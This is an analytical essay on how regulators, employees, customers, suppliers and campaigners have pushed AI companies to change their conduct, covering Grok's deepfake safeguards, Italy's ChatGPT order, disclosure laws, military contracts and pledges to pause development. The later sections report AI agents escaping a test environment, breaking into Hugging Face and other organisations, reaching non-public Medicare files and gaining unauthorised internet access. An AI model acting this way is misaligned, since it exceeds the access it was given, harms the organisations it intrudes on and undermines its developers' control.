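In a test by reporters in the US and the UK, Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. This complicates the idea that companies protect people only under legal pressure. Three of xAI's competitors already had the safeguard, perhaps because they feared lawsuits or lost business, or thought such images wrong. Whatever their reason, the refusals show that the safeguard was technically feasible, and that a regulator matters most when a company does not want to add it.

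On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) also found that people without a subscription could still alter pictures through the "Edit Image" button, although X had announced that only subscribers could create or edit images. X later told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that the original total was unknown, and that ten days was too long to wait for technical restrictions after the companies had declared a crisis. xAI gave no figures showing whether its restrictions had worked on the separate app and website.

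The Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, which supports victims, called the January restrictions "not enough", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026).

### How much did each regulator's powers matter?

The authorities that pressed X and xAI had different powers. Ofcom can fine a company £18m or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. The Canadian privacy commissioner can recommend changes but can't impose a fine. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines cut off access.

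Blocking Grok got quick results, but the governments soon gave up their leverage by restoring access. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January and restored it five days later, after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Indonesia's block lasted about three weeks. Malaysia lifted its 12-day block on 23 January because X had added safeguards, but a few days later Grok was still complying with two-thirds of the Reuters reporters' requests in other countries. Either Malaysia got better protection than Britain and America, or it accepted safeguards that did not work well.

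Canada's commissioner cannot fine companies but still obtained some commitments on Grok. The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator on all their products until they could prove that its safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to pay for an annual independent audit, monitor proactively for sexualised deepfakes and set up a formal process for spotting privacy problems in new products. The companies accepted measures that cost little and rejected the one that would have interrupted their business, as Baron and Diermeier's inequality predicts for a weak threat. If the audits take place, they could also help people outside Canada, because they would cover the safeguards on all three versions of Grok.

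The European Union's Digital Services Act is a strong law, but X largely ignored it until officials looked likely to enforce it. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had produced three of these assessments without covering its chatbot, Grok, in any of them. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

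The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January and had not announced a decision by early December. Ofcom had gathered most of its evidence by October but had not decided whether X broke the law, though it had already made X fix a flaw that let some accounts see pornography without an age check. French police searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a criminal investigation, and Musk did not attend a hearing there in April. The Canadian commissioner upheld the complaint in June but did not consider it resolved. X and xAI therefore made their main changes in January in response to what these authorities might do, before any of them had ruled.

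An EU ban on AI systems that make sexualised deepfakes of real people without consent took effect in December 2026. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such systems, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. A campaign called Get Grok Gone had also gone to Apple and Google in January, asking them to remove Grok from their app stores. In Britain, Ofcom has proposed that platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. This would help a woman only if she learns that an image of her exists.

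### What did Italy's order change for everyone else?

Italy's dispute with OpenAI in 2023 is an earlier and clearer example, because one regulator made specific demands and the changes OpenAI made to meet them applied in different places. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. A fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details that month. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, and restored it on 28 April after making several changes.

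Only users in Italy had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, before returning to ChatGPT. People throughout Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, got a form to object to OpenAI training on their data. Users worldwide got a setting to turn off their chat history, and OpenAI did not train on conversations held while it was off.

The first two changes follow the law closely. The Garante had demanded age checks for Italy, while the right to object comes from a European regulation that other countries' authorities could also enforce. Those authorities had set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in mid-April, so OpenAI had good reason to expect the same demand elsewhere in Europe.

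The worldwide setting is harder to attribute to the Italian ban. OpenAI introduced it on 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, but Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that it came from months of work and not from the ban. She may well have been right, since a company can rarely design and release such a feature in under four weeks, though the ban could still have affected the release date. The setting also burdened the company less than a worldwide age check would have, because most people never change their settings, while an age check interrupts everybody.

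### Do regulators act only when somebody mobilises?

One objection is that regulators do not act on their own. If journalists and advocates prompt them, organised pressure might be responsible for the protections that seem to come from the law.

The Grok case supports part of this reply. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports" as its reason for investigating, and the Canadian commissioner began with news stories. Advocates at AI Forensics and the Center for Countering Digital Hate also estimated the scale of the problem, which the authorities could not learn from the companies. When the commissioner asked xAI how many harmful images people had made on its separate app and website, it said it had no reliable way to count them. X reported only that it had removed 126 posts after complaints from Canadian users.

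But press attention alone had not been enough. The reports of May 2025 did not lead to comparable government action, and xAI later made its image tools more powerful. By January there were far more images, some of them showed children, and regulators could see the evidence because the replies were public.

Publicity doesn't explain where the companies gave way either. American newspapers covered the story heavily, yet Bloomberg reported on 19 January that the tool was still operating in the US with limited government intervention. It seems likely that journalists and advocates influenced when regulators acted, and that the law influenced where the companies gave way.

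The people in the images played a small part in either. Most of the pressure came from proxies, many of whom were responding to other proxies. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, complained publicly in early January and sued xAI on 15 January, the day after X announced its main restrictions. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March. These lawsuits may affect what xAI does next, but they came too late to explain the January changes.

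### Who benefits from a duty to disclose?

Rules that require frontier developers to publish information may help people far beyond the places that pass them. A company can limit a safeguard to the places that require it, but it can't easily stop people elsewhere from reading a document it has published.

Before 2025, these companies decided for themselves what to publish about the safety of their models, subject only to voluntary pledges. Most published a model card or system card, which describes a model's tests and limits, for their main models, but sometimes late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later.

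The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. A delay like Google's or xAI's could now break the law. The maximum penalty of $1m per violation is small for such a company, but so is the cost of publishing a document. The leading developers already published similar frameworks, so the law may mainly make it harder for them to stop.

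xAI published its model card for Grok 4 less than three weeks after the European law's duties began. The law may have prompted it, but so may public criticism that July from researchers at competing companies, who objected that xAI had released the model without a card.

Developers make some disclosures only to the authorities. Under the EU AI Act, they publish a summary of their training data, but give regulators the more detailed technical documents only on request. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and those reports are confidential. Someone in Australia can read a model's public safety report as easily as a Californian can, but has no right to see an incident report.

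This limit matters because AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, can cause trouble in countries whose governments don't oversee them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SB 53 would probably not have required a report of this kind of incident. Its definition of a reportable incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Even if a report were required, it would go to officials in California. Patients in Australia can't complain about an intrusion they haven't heard of, and their government can't investigate one unless it detects the intrusion or somebody reports it to them.

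## How much influence do employees and customers have over military use?

Some groups can influence a company without a regulator because they can withhold something it depends on. Engineers can refuse to build a system, subscribers can cancel, and suppliers can refuse to sell. Disputes over military work show how much these refusals achieve. They also show whom the refusals help, which matters because the people who refuse are seldom the ones threatened by a weapon or a spy agency.

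### How did Google's employees end a military contract?

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Word spread among its employees early in 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Six days later it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

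Pressure from staff is the most likely reason Google gave up the Maven contract, because no regulator had objected and few of Google's users had any reason to notice the project. Google also lost little revenue by doing so. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth $9m. Leaked emails showed hopes of up to $250m a year, but even that would have been less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. If 200 engineers had left, replacing them at $500,000 each would have cost Google $100m. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

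Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Two of its executives explained that countries were competing to lead in AI, and that democracies and companies that shared their values should work together on national security.

By then, refusing military work would have cost Google more. In 2022 the Pentagon had chosen it as one of four suppliers of cloud computing worth up to $9bn in total. Most of its employees also had less leverage than in 2018. Alphabet cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. Nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, signed a letter that year asking it to end military contracts, without success. Resigning had become a weaker threat because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to defence work, leaving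 engineers who objected with fewer places to go. A few star researchers may have gained leverage as competitors bid for them.

None of this proves that Google dropped the pledge because its employees had lost power. But the pledge was voluntary, and once Google no longer feared their reaction, there was little else to stop it from dropping the pledge.

### What happened when Anthropic refused?

In 2026 the refusal came from a supplier, Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200m.

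Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or enforce these limits technically, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

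That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5pm on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

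Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The government was acting partly as a customer and partly as a state. Lin accepted that the Pentagon, like any customer, could choose another supplier, but found that the government had gone further and punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process.

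The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Anthropic could add such restrictions before delivery, so this does not necessarily conflict with Lin's finding that the company can't alter a model once the Pentagon has it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

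The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use Claude, and contractors may use it for other clients. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

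Anthropic had some leverage because the government wanted its models. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the Pentagon official handling the negotiations emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it thought could be useful in cyber defence. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Even so, Anthropic did not get a contract that included its two limits.

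### Was Anthropic acting from conviction?

Anthropic may have refused simply because it thought the two uses were wrong or dangerous. It had prohibited both before the dispute began, and it knew about Hegseth's threats when it refused. It later estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the July agreement.

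Suppose Anthropic thought there was an even chance of losing $2bn in revenue if it refused. The expected loss would have been $1bn, on top of a contract worth up to $200m. Refusal would have made commercial sense only if giving in would have cost more than that in lost staff, customers and reputation.

The prospect of winning customers might have influenced Anthropic's refusal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April order in which the appeals court noted signs that Anthropic had profited from refusing. Amodei had told staff that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude was second in the app store. These gains came after the refusal, so Anthropic could at most have hoped for them when it refused. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according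 to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but it has an interest in a high figure because it is trying to persuade judges that the designation harmed it.

Anthropic's employees may also have influenced the decision without protesting. If many of them joined because of the company's promises about safety, its leaders had reason to expect that giving in would lead to resignations. In that case, outsiders can't easily tell whether the leaders refused out of conviction or to avoid losing staff, because either motive would have led to the same decision.

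Anthropic's convictions probably explain this case better than public pressure does. The heaviest pressure came from the government, and Anthropic resisted it. But it gave up most of its military restrictions during the talks, and in the week of the ultimatum it revised its scaling policy and dropped a pledge to pause development.

Anthropic's motive may matter less to other companies than what happened to it. The appeals court had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but ruled that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. If the ruling stands, any company that wants Pentagon work and builds its own limits into a model will risk the same treatment.

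### Why did OpenAI change its Pentagon contract?

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal, according to SpaceWar. OpenAI claimed in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its deal had more safeguards than Anthropic's. It would run the model on cloud servers with its own safety filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearance would help oversee it.

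But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", the term Anthropic had rejected. It banned the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control, and it banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), that wording did not stop the Pentagon from using personal data bought from brokers.

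On Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced new wording. It prohibited deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons" (a legal category consisting mainly of citizens and permanent residents) and explicitly covered commercially bought data. OpenAI also said that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed" to announce the deal, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

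OpenAI employees and customers had objected over the weekend. Some customers deleted the company's app. The Decoder reports that employees questioned the deal in public, and that Altman's post about the changes began as a message to staff. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar.

The Decoder credits the employees and departing customers with getting OpenAI's attention, but that is the outlet's inference. The content of the change is better evidence of what influenced OpenAI than its timing. OpenAI could not have learned from cancellations alone that the contract failed to cover data from brokers, so stated objections must have shaped the wording, even if the cancellations made the matter more urgent.

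The concession also required the Pentagon to give up little. In February a Pentagon spokesman had said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, according to WFMD. The Pentagon had also just lost one supplier and had reason to avoid losing another. But OpenAI's published wording on autonomous weapons did not change, although that issue was also one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing to sign.

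Outsiders can't be sure how much protection the new wording gives. On 3 March, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. The published clause covers "intentional" surveillance, which may let agencies collect Americans' data while pursuing someone else. The San Antonio Observer's *OpenAI Updates Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits Negotiations Looked ‘Sloppy’* reported that critics also objected to the full contract remaining secret. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but the people under surveillance might never find out.

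### How many customers left ChatGPT?

The QuitGPT boycott campaign claimed more than a million participants, but this count included people who had only pledged to leave or shared its message. Estimates of how many users actually left show more clearly what OpenAI stood to lose. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use.

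| Measure in the US | Change |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | Up 295% on the previous day |
| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average, 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% on the previous 30 days |
| ChatGPT downloads, 28 February | Down 13% on the previous day |
| ChatGPT daily users, 1 March | Down 2% on the previous week |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | Up 51% on the previous day |

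Lee does not give the number of uninstalls behind the 295% rise, which may have been small. If one American user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, a 295% rise would mean about four in 1,000. Even if uninstalls ran at three times the usual rate for four days, the extra ones would amount to less than 1% of users. The 2% fall in daily users is therefore a better guide to the boycott's immediate size, though some of it could be ordinary variation.

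Uninstalls also don't measure cancelled subscriptions, since someone can delete the app and keep paying, or cancel and keep using the free version. Lee's figures end on 3 March, so they don't show how many people later came back. The company can see its own cancellations, but it has more reason to publish good news than bad.

Claude's gains were more visible than ChatGPT's losses. On 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger, so a small fraction of its users switching could make a large difference to Claude. Claude's downloads and subscription revenue had already jumped on 27 February, before most people could have heard of OpenAI's deal, so some of its new customers were probably rewarding Anthropic rather than punishing OpenAI.

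The boycott may have mattered to OpenAI more than a fall of 2% suggests. When the company announced the new wording on Monday 2 March, it couldn't know whether the losses would grow. ChatGPT received more than 5,000 one-star reviews that day. A small change to the contract was an easy way to limit that risk, but the boycott did not make OpenAI give up the contract.

### Did employees gain by acting together across companies?

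Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed a joint letter during the dispute, according to Townhall. A letter from employees of both companies has an advantage over the Maven protest, because a company that refuses military work alone loses the business to a competitor. Hegseth made that threat when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. If every leading developer refused the same uses, the Pentagon could not replace one with another so easily.

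But each company has a reason to abandon a common position, which is the free-rider problem again. After the letter, OpenAI still kept its agreement, and Google did not restore its weapons pledge. The letter had about an eighth as many signatures as the Maven letter, although its signatories came from two companies.

Employees also supported Anthropic in court. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in Washington in a personal capacity. In California, Lin cited a brief by 38 people in the industry as evidence that punishing Anthropic would discourage professional debate about AI's risks. The government had not disputed that its measures would have this effect, so she would probably have reached the same conclusion without the brief.

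The four main cases suggest that what a group can withhold matters less than what the other side must give up.

| Group | What it could withhold | Cost of conceding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's employees, 2018 | Their labour | Small: one contract | Google left Maven and made a weapons pledge that lasted until 2025 |
| Google DeepMind's employees, 2024 | Their labour, after layoffs and dismissals | Larger: a growing defence business | Google kept its military contracts |
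| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude | Large: Pentagon leaders would have had to accept a supplier's limits | Anthropic kept its limits but lost Pentagon work; the dispute is still in court |
| OpenAI's employees and customers, 2026 | Their labour and subscriptions | Small: wording on something the Pentagon said it did not want to do | OpenAI added the wording within three days and kept the contract |

The number of people involved does not explain these results well. A single company withheld a product that Hegseth said had "exquisite capabilities", but still did not get the terms it wanted. OpenAI's critics won a change in three days because neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had to give up much.

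### Who had no part in the bargaining?

The surveillance limits defended by Anthropic and added by OpenAI protect Americans. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and OpenAI's new clause leaves out most people abroad. ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as the United States has people, so the clause does not cover most of OpenAI's users.

Those users could have cancelled too, but there is little sign that many did. According to Lee, ChatGPT's daily users worldwide rose by 3% on 2 March. Those users may not have known that the new protection excluded them, since OpenAI announced it only that evening.

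People in war zones have even less leverage. Someone whose village appears in drone footage has no contract with the company that analyses the footage, and may never learn which company it is. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, called "everyday people and civilians in conflict zones" the biggest losers, TechRadar reported. She expected secrecy to make the effects of military AI very hard to study.

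Others have sometimes acted for the people affected by military use. Google's employees had little to fear from Maven themselves, so when they opposed it in 2018 they were in effect acting for the people in the footage. Human rights and technology justice organisations filed a brief in Anthropic's California case, according to Law360. But that case concerned how the American government had treated an American company. Even if Anthropic had won completely, the Pentagon could still have used another company's model to spy on people abroad.

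Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, by contrast, applied regardless of the target's nationality. People abroad had the most to gain from it, since they are the most likely targets of American weapons. OpenAI says its model can't power fully autonomous weapons because it runs only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves. That protection depends on how OpenAI supplies the model, and the people it protects would have no say if OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to change that arrangement.

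## What have campaigners on catastrophic risk won?

Some AI campaigners speak for nearly everyone alive. They fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping terrorists build a biological weapon or by escaping its developers' control. By Olson's argument, the free-rider problem should keep such a movement tiny. They also lack two kinds of leverage that mattered in earlier cases. Bereaved families can't sue over a disaster that hasn't happened, and few customers have reason to cancel over a distant risk.

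Campaigners have protested outside AI companies' offices, publicly graded the companies, lobbied state attorneys general and helped organise open letters by company staff.

### Did protests and hunger strikes work?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. PauseAI, a group that began in the Netherlands that year, has since held protests in several countries to demand an international pause.

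In September 2025 three activists went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month and called on the company to stop developing more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if its competitors did too. Neither company agreed to these demands.

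Hassabis came close to saying so in January 2026, when he told an interviewer at Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country took part. The hunger strike probably did not change his mind. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes him calling for everybody "to come together" in early 2025, months before the strike. His answer also did not commit Google to anything unless the whole world agreed.

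PauseAI has also tried a smaller demand. After Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, the group protested outside DeepMind's office, and 60 British members of parliament signed its letter accusing Google of breaking a promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The protest came too late to have prompted the report.

Baron and Diermeier's inequality easily explains these results. The protests threatened the companies with a few days of bad publicity, while a long pause could have cost them billions of dollars.

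### How did campaigners change OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI began as a charity, and its non-profit board controlled the company that makes ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control to make it easier to raise money. Campaigners objected that the board had a legal duty to put the charity's mission above profit, and that ordinary investors would have no such duty.

They took this objection to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan. Former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers wrote to both in April 2025. Dozens of Californian charities and labour groups also lobbied, though many cared more about the charity's money than about catastrophic risk.

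On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to its talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. In October the attorneys general allowed the restructuring on conditions. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, the directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns. A safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

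The campaigners did not get everything they wanted, as the restructuring still removed the old cap on investors' profits. But they helped to win binding rules, which no hunger strike or petition had achieved. The attorneys general could threaten OpenAI with an expensive delay, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had reserved the right to cut a planned $30bn investment by $10bn if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. A 20% chance of missing that deadline would have meant an expected loss of $2bn. The conditions did not require OpenAI to give up any revenue.

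The campaigners can't claim all the credit, because Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the plan and the attorneys general might have objected even without any letters.

### Do public scores keep companies to their promises?

In July 2023, four months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. Nine more companies signed later. The commitments carried no penalties, and there was no system for checking whether companies kept them.

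In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports the limitations of its models, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had met the indicator.

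| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Average company | 53% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

A company may score low because it published nothing, even if it did what it promised. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security secret, so the 17% probably understates what they do. Some of the low scorers hardly develop models at all, and Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. It is also hard to credit a high score to the commitments, because OpenAI might have tested its models anyway.

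Other watchdogs have checked promises one at a time. The Midas Project, a small American non-profit, pointed out that Musk's xAI had missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. xAI published one that August. By then, European rules for AI models like xAI's had begun to apply, so the criticism was not the only pressure on the company.

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on whether their safety measures are good enough, which is a harder test than whether they kept their promises. For its AI Safety Index of July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The industry's weakest category was existential safety, which covers preparations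 for AI that could escape human control.

The institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have been more generous. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights for others to inspect and adapt. But the reviewers also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous, a finding that depends less on the reviewers' opinions.

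Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside companies. He cited the fact that five of the nine companies had completed the institute's survey, though hardly any had shown interest at first. But answering a survey is a symbolic response, and some of the companies that answered had weakened the promise that mattered most to campaigners.

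### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had required the company to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them. The version of 24 February 2026 removed that requirement, according to Duffy and Eadicicco in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*. Anthropic replaced it with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of public goals on which it would grade its own progress. It described these as goals rather than hard commitments. It also separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

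Anthropic still makes a narrower promise in its new policy, which Axios quotes: it will delay development if it needs to, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company therefore has to judge both whether a model is too dangerous and whether its competitors are far enough behind. The promise lapses in a close race, when the company is probably most tempted to cut corners.

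Anthropic gave two main reasons. Competitors had not adopted similar policies in the way it had hoped, and the political climate in Washington was against regulation. The company also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

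That argument is reasonable for any one company, but every developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them will ever pause. Campaigners also had little control over the policy, because Anthropic had written the promise itself and could delete it, as Google had deleted its weapons pledge a year earlier. OpenAI can't drop the conditions on its restructuring so easily, because two attorneys general are parties to them.

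The change came in the same week as the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two.

### What happened after the Hugging Face breach?

Within months of these retreats, the same companies were calling for slower progress. In mid-July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The table covers what happened next, drawing on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* and its later *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), among other sources.

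| Date in 2026 | Incident or pressure | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out the breach |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 employees of AI companies publish a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it |
| 30 July | | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations |
| 18 August | | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks and is holding back its largest planned run |
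| 28 August | | OpenAI lifts the hold on that run |
| 12 September | | Dario Amodei calls for slower progress, and heads of other leading developers agree |
| 20 September | An OpenAI research model gains unauthorised internet access | Within days, OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | OpenAI's researchers voice concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | News emerges that OpenAI has shelved its release |
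| 29 September | | Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord |
| 30 September | An official confirms that the FTC is investigating AI companies | |
| 1 October | | OpenAI resumes training |
| 30 November | | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model; OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence |

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research. The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and was much milder than the headlines about it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought so many people were able to sign because they could support preparing to act without agreeing that the time had come. Signatories still disagreed about the idea, and one Google employee signed despite thinking that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, according to The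 Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the letter, so it was not a protest by staff against their managers, as the Maven letter had been. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter at once, while Meta declined to comment although its AI chief scientist had signed. Endorsing the letter required nothing of the companies, because its request was addressed to the government.

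### What made OpenAI pause?

OpenAI's pauses went beyond what the letter had requested, so they were not simply a concession to it. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that the company attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous models. A company might not admit to giving in to its staff, but the timing supports OpenAI's account. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) says that OpenAI immediately stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet. The company had learned of its role in the breach about a week before the letter appeared, so some of these restrictions probably predate the letter.

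The September pause is even easier to attribute to an incident. It began within days of the model gaining internet access, and no new letter or law came in between. It ended once OpenAI had cut off that access and had teams of agents test its defences by trying to break out.

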